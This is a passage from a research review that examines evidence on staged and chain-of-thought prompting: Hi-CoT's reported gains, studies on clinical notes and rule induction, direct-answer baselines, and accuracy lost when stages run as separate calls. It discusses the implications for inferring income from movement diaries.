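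Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why this should help. First, a model that writes its whole plan at the start, as in plan-and-solve prompting, may drift away from the plan as it works, whereas Hi-CoT makes it plan again after every result. Second, writing each instruction forces the model to condense everything so far into a single short goal, which should reduce repetition and aimless exploration. Their experiments measured accuracy and length but not drift or repetition, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

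The Hi-CoT tests covered 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters: eight from the Qwen3 family and five smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The five benchmarks were AIME24, AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which range from school competition problems to olympiad level. On average, Hi-CoT was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than plain chain-of-thought prompting, and its responses were 13.9% shorter. Its average accuracy was higher for all 13 models.

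The abstract also mentions gains of "up to 61.4%". This is a relative figure, and it matches the rise in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average accuracy from 19.7% to 31.8%, or 12.1 points. Some of the other large gains involve very few problems. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, Qwen3-14B went from 3.3% to 23.3% with Hi-CoT, solving seven problems instead of one, while Qwen3-32B solved three instead of four.

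Huang and colleagues also tried a relaxed version, which asks for the same alternation but drops the instruction to follow the format strictly. On average, it scores about 4.6 points higher than plain chain-of-thought prompting, so roughly three quarters of the benefit remains without that instruction.

The fuller version of plan-and-solve prompting, which starts by extracting the variables, is the closest thing in the experiment to a staged prompt over data. Across the 13 models it averaged only about 0.8 points more than plain chain-of-thought prompting. If Hi-CoT's gains are real, they seem to come from letting the model revise its plan after each result, which a fixed sequence of extraction, analysis and inference doesn't allow.

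### Did a length limit produce the gains?

The baseline scores in this experiment are strangely low. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for many of the same models on two of the same benchmarks, with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

| Model and benchmark | Plain chain-of-thought, Huang and colleagues | Hi-CoT | Published, thinking off | Published, thinking on |
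|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 61.8 | 72.2 | 87.4 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 69.2 | 76.6 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME24 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH500 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 88.6 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 81.4 |

In every row, the model scores lower with Hi-CoT than it does without thinking in the technical report. The distilled DeepSeek models show the same pattern. The largest scored 74.2 on MATH500 with plain chain-of-thought prompting and 82.6 with Hi-CoT, but 94.3 in the technical report.

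The most likely explanation is that the experiment capped the length of responses. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and a response that hits the limit before giving a boxed answer counts as wrong. Huang and colleagues don't state a limit, so this is an inference, and some other difference in settings could be responsible. But their results support it. With plain chain-of-thought prompting, the Thinking version of Qwen3-4B averaged 19.7%, while the Instruct version, which has no thinking mode, averaged 54.2%. A model trained to reason at length should not do so much worse at mathematics unless its responses were cut off.

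The size of the gains also fits the explanation that a limit was cutting off long responses. Hi-CoT added 12.1 points for the Thinking version and only 2.6 for the Instruct version. Huang and colleagues note that the Instruct version's responses did not get much shorter, because they were already short. If a limit was the cause, any prompt that shortened responses would let more of them finish and so raise accuracy, even if the reasoning was no better.

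This would still be a useful result for somebody who has to keep responses short, but it wouldn't carry over to staged prompts over data. With a prompt like HiCoTraj's, the model writes out a list of facts and a page of patterns that it might otherwise skip, so responses will usually be longer. Under a tight length limit, such a prompt could lower accuracy by the same mechanism.

### The claim of 100% accuracy

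Huang and colleagues also looked separately at the responses that followed the Hi-CoT format exactly. On AMC and MATH500, these responses reached 100% accuracy and were up to 75.4% shorter. Huang and colleagues suggest that unstructured prompts leave a great deal of current models' reasoning ability unused.

To count as correctly formatted, a response had to alternate instructions and executions, keep its steps in the required structure and end with a boxed answer. This excludes every response that was cut off at the length limit. It probably also excludes most responses in which the model got stuck, tried another approach and misnumbered its steps. The remaining responses are mostly to problems that were easy for the model, and models do well on easy problems with any prompt.

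An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model gets 40 easy problems and 60 hard ones, and with any prompt it solves all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. With Hi-CoT, it follows the format perfectly in 30 of its easy solutions and breaks it in the other 70 responses. Accuracy on the well-formatted responses is 100%, but the format has not improved overall accuracy, which is still 40%.

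The published scores also limit how many responses can have been in the right format. If every correctly formatted response was right, the share of such responses can't exceed the model's overall accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 36.1% on AMC with Hi-CoT, so if it is one of the models that reached 100% accuracy on correctly formatted responses, at least 63.9% of its responses broke the format. Huang and colleagues write that models "occasionally revert to unstructured outputs", but this would be more than occasional.

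Huang and colleagues also left AIME24 out of this analysis because some models produced no correctly formatted responses on it. AIME24 is the hardest of the five benchmarks for nearly all the models, so these formatting failures are what one would expect if correct formatting mostly identifies easy problems. A fair test would check how often plain chain-of-thought prompting solved the problems on which the Hi-CoT response was well formatted, but they don't report that comparison.

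They acknowledge that the method depends on models keeping to the format, and that its rigid structure might not suit more open-ended tasks. Inferring income from a diary is much more open-ended than solving a competition problem.

### Evidence from clinical notes

Fixed steps have helped with at least one data task. In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning*, Luo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to find the phrases in emergency department notes that answer each part of OPQRST. Clinicians use this mnemonic when they ask about a symptom's onset, provocation or palliation (what makes it worse or better), quality, region or radiation, severity, and time.

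Their prompt has the model follow steps modelled on how a physician reads. To find the onset, the model first identifies the wording that introduces the patient's main complaint, such as "presents with", then the complaint itself, then the phrase for when it began. Each step depends on the one before, since a note may give start times for several symptoms and only one is the main complaint. In a final self-verification step, the model reviews its reasoning before it answers. The prompt also contains definitions and three solved examples, so it is few-shot.

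Luo and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, on 85 samples that a physician had labelled. For onset, they compared three versions:

| Version | F1 for onset |
|---|---|
| Definition and examples only | 0.77 |
| With the fixed steps added | 0.84 |
| With self-verification added as well | 0.94 |

The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. The results table appears to swap the labels of the first two versions, and the text gives the middle score as 0.86. The order above matches the text, in which the steps add seven points and self-verification adds about eight more.

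The largest single gain came from having the model check its work. HiCoTraj has no such step, and Xie and colleagues might have gained more accuracy by adding one than they did from either of the stages they tested.

The gains are also based on few cases. The test set has 63 onset phrases, so seven points of F1 is about four or five phrases. A language model judged whether the extracted phrases matched the physician's, although its judgements agreed well with a human's. Luo and colleagues ran the ablation only for onset, and they ran the model at a temperature of 1.0, so its answers could vary between runs. They observed that without the reasoning steps, the model often misplaced the markers around its answer, which would make a correct answer hard for a program to read. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better formatting.

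Another of their comparisons is less favourable to fixed steps. They tried a prompt that listed the steps as rules, without definitions or examples. For five of the seven kinds of phrase, it did better than the four other standard prompts they tested, including a chain-of-thought prompt. For onset, it scored 0.303, the lowest of any prompt. The full prompt scored 0.944 with the same steps, so the steps were of little use to this model unless the prompt showed how to carry them out. HiCoTraj's prompt has no examples, and the two models Xie and colleagues used are smaller than Llama-2-13B, though newer.

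### One prompt or several on the same notes

Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026), in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, compared one large prompt with five smaller ones on the same data. SDOH stands for social determinants of health, the living conditions that affect people's health. The task was to find every mention of a patient's tobacco, alcohol and drug use, living situation and employment, along with details such as amounts and dates. The large prompt covered all five categories, and each smaller prompt covered one.

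The study divides the work by topic, while a staged prompt divides it by kind of thinking, so the study is only indirect evidence about staged prompts. It does test the more general idea that a model works better when it does one thing at a time.

The results were mixed. In the first test, on 30 notes and without examples, the single prompt scored 0.806 and the separate prompts 0.786. The separate prompts found about as many of the real mentions but produced more false ones. Dogan and colleagues then added 50 solved examples, took the majority answer from three runs, and used code to correct errors and remove invalid entries. On a new set of 30 notes, the separate prompts scored 0.929 and the single prompt 0.890. Voting and clean-up code are good at removing false mentions, which may be why the separate prompts did better in the second test.

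The 3.9-point difference is hard to trust with so few notes. On the full test set, their best model scored 0.866, which is 2.4 points below the single prompt's score on the small sample and 6.3 points below that of the separate prompts. Scores on a sample this small can therefore be wrong by about as much as the difference between the two methods.

The other additions had larger effects. On the first set of notes, adding 50 solved examples to the separate prompts raised their score from 0.786 to 0.881, but using 100 examples lowered it to 0.756. Voting added about six points on the second set. A researcher who can label 50 cases would probably gain more by using them as examples than by reorganising the prompt, at least for extraction.

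Smaller models had trouble with the task in any form. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the models in the HiCoTraj experiment, scored 0.591 on the full test set. It often did not follow the output format and sometimes reported facts from the solved examples as if they were in the patient's note.

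## When does written step-by-step analysis fail to help, or do harm?

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Later experiments found that it lowered accuracy on some kinds of task.

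### Reading clinical notes

A movement diary is more like a clinical note than a maths problem. Clinical notes record events, and the reader often has to infer something they don't state. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from clinical texts in nine languages. The tasks range from choosing a diagnosis to marking every medical term in a note or writing a summary.

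Each of the 95 models did the tasks with two prompts. One required only the answer, in a fixed format. The other told the model to solve the task step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 models scored lower. The other 13 gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than one point. Even the strongest models scored lower. On a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over all tasks, GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3.

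Wu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step analysis hurts weaker models more. They sorted the models into fifths by their score with the answer-only prompt, and the top fifth lost 5.8% of its score on average, while the bottom fifth lost 9.9%. But strong models aren't protected, and they lost more in points. Averaging the losses listed for each model gives about 2.4 points for the top fifth and less than 2 for the bottom fifth, which started with scores of only about 10 to 22.

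The losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the note. Wu and colleagues used a program to find the medical concepts in each note and in the model's reasoning, and compared the two lists. Suppose a note contains ten concepts, and the reasoning mentions eight of them along with four others. Coverage is then 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, and overlap is 8 ÷ 14, or about 0.57, because the two texts together contain 14 different concepts. As either measure rose, scores rose and the gap between the two prompts narrowed.

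This is the study's most encouraging result for staged prompts, because an extraction stage is meant to keep the reasoning close to the source. However, scores with the answer-only prompt also rose on the same notes, without any written reasoning, so part of the pattern must come from the notes themselves. A short, clear note is easier both to cover and to answer questions about. Making a model list every concept would raise coverage on the difficult notes without making them easier, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether it would raise accuracy.

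They also had OpenAI's o3 look for mistakes in the written reasoning of four models, on one task predicting deaths in hospital and two diagnosis tasks. It found invented or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. Omissions of important facts were rare (3% or less), except in a model trained mainly to answer medical questions, which omitted important facts in 88% of responses. A clinician confirmed 97% of the inventions that o3 flagged in a sample, though this doesn't show how many it missed. The clinician also found cases where a model treated a past illness as current. A staged prompt might prevent this by requiring a date and a line number for every fact.

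Numbers, units and abbreviations were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers than in the reasoning behind right ones. This suggests that written step-by-step analysis may be less reliable for movement diaries, which consist largely of times and durations.

The instruction in this experiment was generic, which limits what the results can show about staged prompts. Wu and colleagues tried four other wordings on four models, including one that told the model to break the task into steps and reason as a clinician would. Each model still lost between 2 and 3 points on average. But none of the wordings named the steps, separated facts from interpretation or listed what to look for. The results are good evidence that just asking for an analysis doesn't help with this kind of data, but a prompt with defined stages could do better.

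Still, a staged prompt also makes the model write at length before it answers, so any loss caused by length itself would affect it too. In the four models that Wu and colleagues examined for this, the loss grew with the length of the reasoning, from about 5% to about 15% for GPT-4o. Models write more about difficult notes, so difficulty may explain part of this growth. But scores with the answer-only prompt fell much less across the same notes, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.

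### Finding a rule and applying one

In the analysis stage, a model has to find patterns, and some evidence suggests that models do this worse when they reason in writing first. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on puzzles where the model sees a few inputs with their outputs and must work out the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the hidden rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so the list 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89. Across nine sets of puzzles, the models were right about 30% of the time when they answered directly and about 25% of the time when they reasoned first.

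To find where the reasoning failed, Zheng and colleagues tested models separately on stating the rule and on applying the correct rule when given it. The models were consistently worse at stating the rule.

The models also often reached the right answer with the wrong rule. On a set of puzzles about translating made-up words, they succeeded at both halves of the work in only 5.3% of cases, but 16.7% of their answers were right when they reasoned in the ordinary way. In the list puzzle above, Llama 3.1 405B wrote down a rule about numbers larger than the next number in the list. That rule gives the wrong result for the new list, but the model's final answer was correct. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a model can recognise a pattern without putting it into words, and that a poor written version interferes with this ability.

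The distance between the examples and the answer also seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy mostly fell as this filler got longer. On two of the puzzle sets, though, the filler did less harm than real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must cause some of the harm.

In HiCoTraj, Xie and colleagues have the model link movement to income using what it learned in training about shops, jobs and wages, and the analysis stage asks it to describe one person. The puzzles instead require the model to derive a rule from examples. A few-shot version of HiCoTraj would be much closer to the puzzles if it showed the model labelled diaries and asked what distinguishes high earners from low earners. Written analysis could then fail to help or do harm, as it could in the time series method that begins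 by comparing labelled examples from each class.

The 16 models are all from early 2025 or before, so the size of the loss may be out of date. But the gap between finding a rule and applying one suggests that a prompt should include a good rule when one is already known.

The puzzle results also complicate the finding that written steps help with symbolic tasks, because the losses were larger on puzzles made of symbols and grids than on those made of words. Arithmetic only requires the model to carry out a procedure it has already learned, while the puzzles require it to discover the procedure first. This difference probably matters more than whether the task contains symbols.

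Applying known rules can also be hard when one rule depends on another. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested this with simplified cases from American trade secret law. Each case lists four facts, each favouring the plaintiff or the defendant, and a diagram connects the facts to broader legal concerns. The model gets the rules in the prompt and compares a current case with a precedent in three tasks.

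| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy of five reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the differences that could make the precedent a poor guide | 100% |
| 2 | Decide whether a lawyer could emphasise one given difference, and whether an opponent could play it down | 64.8% to 92.1% |
| 3 | List every difference that a lawyer could emphasise and an opponent could not play down | 11.5% to 34.0% |

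These tasks roughly match extraction, analysis and inference, but part of the decline comes from how Task 3 is scored rather than from the work becoming more abstract. An answer to Task 3 counts as correct only if the complete list is right. Suppose two cases have four differences, as in the study's worked example, and the model judges each one correctly 78.7% of the time, the Task 2 score of the thinking version of Qwen3. It would get all four right 0.787⁴, or 38%, of the time, which is not far above its actual score of 34.0%.

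The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-5. Its Task 2 score of 92.1% would predict 72% on Task 3, but no model scored above 34.0%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had additional trouble combining the judgements. Individual errors matter less for an income label than for a complete list, because a model can misjudge one of HiCoTraj's five indicators and still choose the right bracket.

The study compares tasks and models, but not staged and unstaged prompts. No model received correct Task 2 judgements before it attempted Task 3, so staging might have helped. Reasoning trained into the model clearly helped. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 78.7% on Task 2 and 34.0% on Task 3, while the non-thinking version scored 30.0% and 0%.

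Ordering the steps differently can't make up for knowledge that a model can't use. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked models that read images to classify plants and animals at every level of a taxonomy, from broad groups down to species. Given four options each time, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right plant species for 55% of pictures, but chose correctly at every level for only 33%. Prompts that specified the level, asked for step-by-step reasoning or, for birds, included the entire taxonomy helped marginally at best.

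### When the direct answer already contains reasoning

The losses and gains above are differences between two prompts, measured on the assumption that a model answers directly when told to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) showed that models often do not. When 29 open-weight models were told to show no working under any circumstances, they still gave long answers to about a third of a set of grade-school maths problems.

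One study compared two ways of getting a direct answer. A requested answer comes from a prompt that asks for the final answer alone, though the model can still write anything. A forced answer is one where the researcher writes the opening of the reply, such as the start of an answer box, and stops the model after at most 16 tokens (words or word fragments), which leaves no room for written reasoning. Only four of the 20 published comparisons the study reviewed constrained the direct answer in any way.

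For some models, the measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the baseline. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, was the most accurate of the 36 models tested. On competition mathematics, with its built-in reasoning switched off, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting over a baseline of requested answers and 16.0 points over a baseline of forced answers. The requested-answer baseline already included most of the benefit of reasoning, because the model had written long replies to 79% of the requests for an answer alone.

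A short formula explains the gap. Let *F* be the accuracy of forced answers, *C* the accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, and *w* the share of requested answers that are long. If long replies are as accurate as chain-of-thought replies and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then the accuracy of requested answers is

> *R* = (1 − *w*) × *F* + *w* × *C*

Subtracting this from *C* gives the gain that a researcher would measure against requested answers:

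> *C* − *R* = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*)

For Qwen4-Max, this is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured.

The same thing can happen in a test of a staged prompt. Suppose model A gets 40 of 100 diaries right with forced answers and 50 with a staged prompt, so written analysis adds 10 points. If A also reasons unprompted in 80% of its "direct" answers, and does so about as well as with the stages, it gets 48 right when asked, but not forced, to answer directly, and the staged prompt appears to add only 2 points. Model B never reasons unprompted, and the staged prompt takes it from 40 to 44. A researcher who uses requested answers as the baseline would conclude that the stages help B more than A, though written analysis helps A more than twice as much.

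Reversals like this were common. Ariel and colleagues found that switching from one baseline to the other changed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. On the grade-school problems, rewording the request for a direct answer changed the order of 13% of pairs, but only 1% when answers were forced.

Adding solved examples can distort a test in another way. Five example questions with bare answers nearly stopped the models from reasoning on the grade-school problems, cutting the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples seemed to lower accuracy by 5.7 points compared with requested answers, but raised it by 2.9 points compared with forced answers. A researcher who adds labelled diaries to a prompt could easily mistake the effect of lost reasoning for harm done by the diaries.

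The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a staged prompt with requested answers shows whether it beats the simpler prompt someone would otherwise use, which may lead the model to write an analysis anyway. Testing whether written analysis helps at all requires forced answers. With a small fixed set of labels, such as six income brackets, forcing an answer is easy on models that researchers can run themselves. Reporting scores for the staged prompt, requested answers and forced answers, along with the share of long replies, would cover both questions.

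Spontaneous reasoning probably doesn't explain the losses on clinical notes. Wu and colleagues used requested answers, so some of their models may have reasoned in both conditions. But the factor 1 − *w* lies between 0 and 1, so reasoning in the baseline shrinks both gains and losses and cannot turn a gain into a loss. If the formula holds for clinical text, the true losses were larger than the published ones.

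The formula was less reliable outside mathematics. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, chain-of-thought prompting added only 0.7 points for the typical model, long answers often contained no reasoning, and the correction didn't help. Inferring an income from a diary may resemble these questions more than competition mathematics, so researchers would do better to run both baselines than to estimate one from the other.

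### Models that are trained to reason

For a reasoning model, the step-by-step prompt adds a second round of reasoning to one that happens anyway. Wu and colleagues' results let a reader separate the two, because they ran several Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. These are the scores on clinical text for Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in the HiCoTraj experiment:

| Qwen3-8B | Answer-only prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
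|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Thinking off | 33.9 | 33.3 |

Wu and colleagues ran eight Qwen3 models on clinical text with thinking mode on and off, and all eight scored higher with it on. Thinking mode added about 6 points with the answer-only prompt, while asking for step-by-step analysis in the reply lowered the score in both modes. In their title, Wu and colleagues blame chain of thought for the losses, but these results suggest the cause was the prompt's request for analysis in the reply, since reasoning before the reply helped.

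Worked examples can also hinder models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three models grade-school maths problems with varying amounts of guidance. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. The two columns with examples show the best result across different numbers of examples and methods of extracting the answer.

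| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples from the dataset | Worked examples by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Examples from the dataset hurt Mathstral, a model built for mathematics, and slightly hurt Qwen. They helped Llama, the least specialised of the three, but no more than the short phrase did. Pushkin and colleagues think that examples in an unfamiliar style distract a model that already knows how to lay out a solution. The models did better with examples they wrote themselves, which fits this explanation.

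The title describes a trend over time, but all three models are from 2024 and differ mainly in specialisation. "Let's think step by step" still helped all three. In staged prompts, a prescribed layout could distract a model in the same way as a prescribed style, especially if the model's own approach is better, but nobody has shown this for data tasks.

Pushkin and colleagues' results also show how easily a formatting problem can be mistaken for poor reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% with one worked example in the prompt and a simple rule for finding the final answer in the output. The same solutions scored 86.9% when they asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. A staged prompt with a strict output format should be checked for the same problem, because a low score may only mean that the program couldn't find the label.

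Developers' advice has moved away from generic reasoning instructions. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series reasoning models, since they reason internally and "think step by step" can sometimes make them worse. That page covers models such as o3 and o4-mini and is now filed as legacy material. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends starting with a fresh baseline when moving from an older model. A staged prompt tuned on an earlier model therefore needs testing again, including against a version without the stages.

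Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* gave similar advice for an earlier generation of its Claude models. It recommended starting with general instructions and adding step-by-step ones only to fix problems, because a model's own approach may be better than one a person prescribes.

Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, is more favourable to stages. It covers Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models, and recommends numbered steps "when the order or completeness of steps matters". For long documents, it suggests having the model quote the relevant passages before starting the task. In its example, the model first collects quotations from a patient's records and appointment history, then uses them to list information that would help a doctor with the diagnosis. This is an extraction stage followed by a form of analysis, with the inference left to the doctor. Anthropic says quoting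 helps the model focus on the relevant content, but gives no measurements for this technique, so this counts as experienced advice rather than a test result.

Testing whether written step-by-step analysis helps has become harder on the newest Claude models. On Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, thinking is always on, and developers can no longer write the opening of the model's reply, which is how Ariel and colleagues forced direct answers. Researchers can still compare a staged prompt with a plain request on these models, but not with an answer given without reasoning.

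### Criteria that the model would not choose itself

A staged prompt tells a model to reason and specifies what it should consider. A reasoning model reasons anyway, so the case for using stages with one rests on specifying what to consider. Similarly, OpenAI discourages asking its o-series models to explain their reasoning, but advises developers to state their constraints explicitly and be very specific about what counts as success.

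Some criteria are conventions that a model can't be expected to guess. In the trade secret study, a difference between two cases matters only if one side can emphasise it and the other can't play it down, under precise definitions of "emphasise" and "play down". A capable model left to decide which differences matter might give a sensible answer by another standard. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, models were better at applying a given rule than at finding one, which supports supplying such criteria.

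However well a model reasons, it cannot know a movement study's own conventions unless the prompt states them. A researcher may want to estimate income from working hours and commuting while ignoring the names of churches and restaurants, which may reveal religion or ethnicity. Or "regular worker" may have to mean somebody who arrives at the same workplace within the same half hour on at least four days a week, to match an earlier survey. A model that sets its own criteria might also judge one person by their shops and the next by their working hours, which makes the labels hard to compare across 6,000 diaries.

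The argument supports the criteria more strongly than it supports the stages. A researcher could put the same criteria in a single list, ask for a label, and let the model choose the order of work. The stages help beyond the criteria only if the order matters, for example because it delays the model's first guess. That is plausible, but the studies described here didn't test it, and a model with thinking mode on may form its guess before it writes the first stage.

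Poorly chosen criteria can also do harm. Without set criteria, a strong model might ignore neighbourhood and commuting when a diary has little evidence about them, but HiCoTraj's prompt requires a number for both. Poorly chosen criteria can do more harm with a more capable model, because they replace better judgement.

An experiment could separate the effect of the criteria from that of the stages by running four prompts on the same diaries with the same reasoning setting. All four would contain the question and the allowed labels. The first would contain nothing else, the second would add the criteria, the third the stages, and the fourth both. If the criteria alone did as well as the full prompt, the stages would add nothing to accuracy on that model, and the researcher could drop them.

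## Should the stages run in one call or in several?

For most users, one call for all the stages is better. Separate calls cost more and take longer, and they can lower accuracy sharply if the later calls don't receive the original data. They make sense mainly when the model should extract facts without knowing the question, or when a person or program has to check the facts before the model interprets them.

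### Four ways to run the same stages

HiCoTraj's three stages could run in one prompt, in successive turns of a conversation, or in separate calls. Xie and colleagues don't say which they used.

In prompt chaining, each stage is a separate call, and a program passes the output of one call to the next. In the strictest version, the program passes on only the latest output, so the call that chooses the income bracket receives only a description of the person's habits. Re-grounding means including the diary again in a later call.

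| Arrangement | Does the extraction stage have the question? | What the inference stage receives |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Yes | Diary, facts, patterns |
| Conversation | Only if the user includes it early | Diary, facts, patterns |
| Separate calls, latest output only | Only if its prompt includes it | Patterns |
| Separate calls, re-grounded | Only if its prompt includes it | Diary, patterns |

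The usual argument for chaining, or splitting the stages across several calls, is that a model does better with one job at a time. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance* recommends it because each subtask then gets the model's full attention. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) describes switching to separate phases after a single long prompt silently skipped sections of the template. The paper includes no controlled comparison of the two designs.

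### Why multiplying error rates misleads

The usual argument against chaining is that errors compound. Suppose the extraction stage is right for 95% of diaries, the analysis stage for 90% and the inference stage for 85%. If the errors are independent and no stage corrects an earlier stage's mistakes, the pipeline is right for 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 73% of diaries.

Errors are not independent in practice. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that when a model misreads a constraint early on, everything that depends on it tends to fail together. This has a limited effect, because with these three rates the share of diaries for which every stage is right must be between 70% and 85%. It is 70% if no diary has more than one error, because the failures then add up to 5 + 10 + 15 = 30%. It is 85% if the other two stages fail only on diaries where the inference stage also fails.

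A bigger problem is the assumption that every stage must be right for the answer to be right. The model may still reach the right income bracket after missing a park visit that has no bearing on income, or after writing a bad description. A later stage may also correct an earlier one.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often such corrections happen. One model proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, a second answered the question after seeing that proposal, and a third reviewed the result. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best repair rate, 10.0% in the middle role, and it changed a correct answer to a wrong one only 0.25% of the time. The other repair rates were between 1.3% and 5.2%. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the final answers were about 18 percentage points more accurate than the first proposals on one test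 set and no more accurate on the other two. Most early errors therefore survived, even though every stage received the question.

Later errors can also do more damage than early ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning about grade-school maths problems. An error at the second step cut accuracy by about 15%, and one at the last of four steps cut it by about 52%. The model could probably recover from the early errors because the problem was still in its context.

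Early errors are harder to find in later stages that don't have the source. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o detected 72.0% of invented claims at the first stage of a pipeline, but only 50.9% by the fourth. In one example, a growth rate calculated from a false cost figure looks like a separate finding. With diary data, an invented eight-hour stay at Lupita's Kitchen could become "works in hospitality", which leaves out the hours a reader might have questioned. The extracted facts should therefore be checked straight after extraction.

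The multiplication also leaves out losses that occur without an error. A stage can do exactly what its prompt asks and still omit something a later stage needs.

### How much accuracy separate calls can lose

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *The Decomposition Tax* by running the same pipeline in two ways. In the strict version, each call received only the previous call's output. In the re-grounded version, each call also received the original problem. The model, stages, prompts and length limit stayed the same, so the difference in accuracy, which they call the decomposition tax, comes from hiding the problem from the later stages.

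The tests covered 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a harder variant of a set of grade-school word problems. Each comparison used the same 200 problems for both versions. In the main pipeline, one of the four calls listed the problem's quantities and its question, another wrote the arithmetic expressions, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format.

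The largest loss was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline with the standard length limit, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Newer models lost accuracy too. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by gemma-3-12B and three models from the study's newest group. For those three, the re-grounded score is the strict score plus the published loss.

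| Model | Four calls, strict | Four calls, re-grounded | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

In all four rows, a single call with ordinary step-by-step reasoning did best. Across all 444 comparisons, the re-grounded pipeline scored 7.0 points below a single call on average and beat it in only 127. The true gap may be larger, since some single calls hit the length limit before finishing. Re-grounding typically recovered about two thirds of what the strict pipeline lost by splitting the stages across calls.

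Re-grounding also makes prompts longer, which might have helped by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo with three models on GSM-Hard. They put the problem back into each call but replaced all of its words, or all but one, with blanks. The layout and word count stayed the same, and the placebo added at least 60% as many extra tokens as real re-grounding. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points, so the later stages had been missing the problem's content. The study did not run the placebo on MATH-500 or test how well a strict pipeline would do if it spent the extra tokens on more reasoning.

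Restoring half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the loss, and restoring three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. By analogy, a researcher who gives a later stage the diary again should probably include all of it rather than a sample of its lines.

### What the extraction stage should hand on

The loss depended heavily on what a stage was told to write. In an invented example, a shirt costs $12 more than a hat, the two together cost $40, and the task is to find the price of the hat. If a stage lists only the quantities and the question, it passes on "$12, $40, price of the hat". The next stage can't solve the problem from that list because it omits that $12 is a difference and $40 a total. If the stage also keeps the relationships, it passes on "shirt = hat + 12, shirt + hat = 40", and the next stage can work out the answer, $14.

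Bu and colleagues varied both what a stage kept and whether it wrote a list or prose. These are the points that gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500 in a three-stage pipeline:

| What the stage keeps | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

The loss is large when a stage outputs only a list of bare quantities. Telling the stage to include "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0, even though the output was still a list. The same instruction reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

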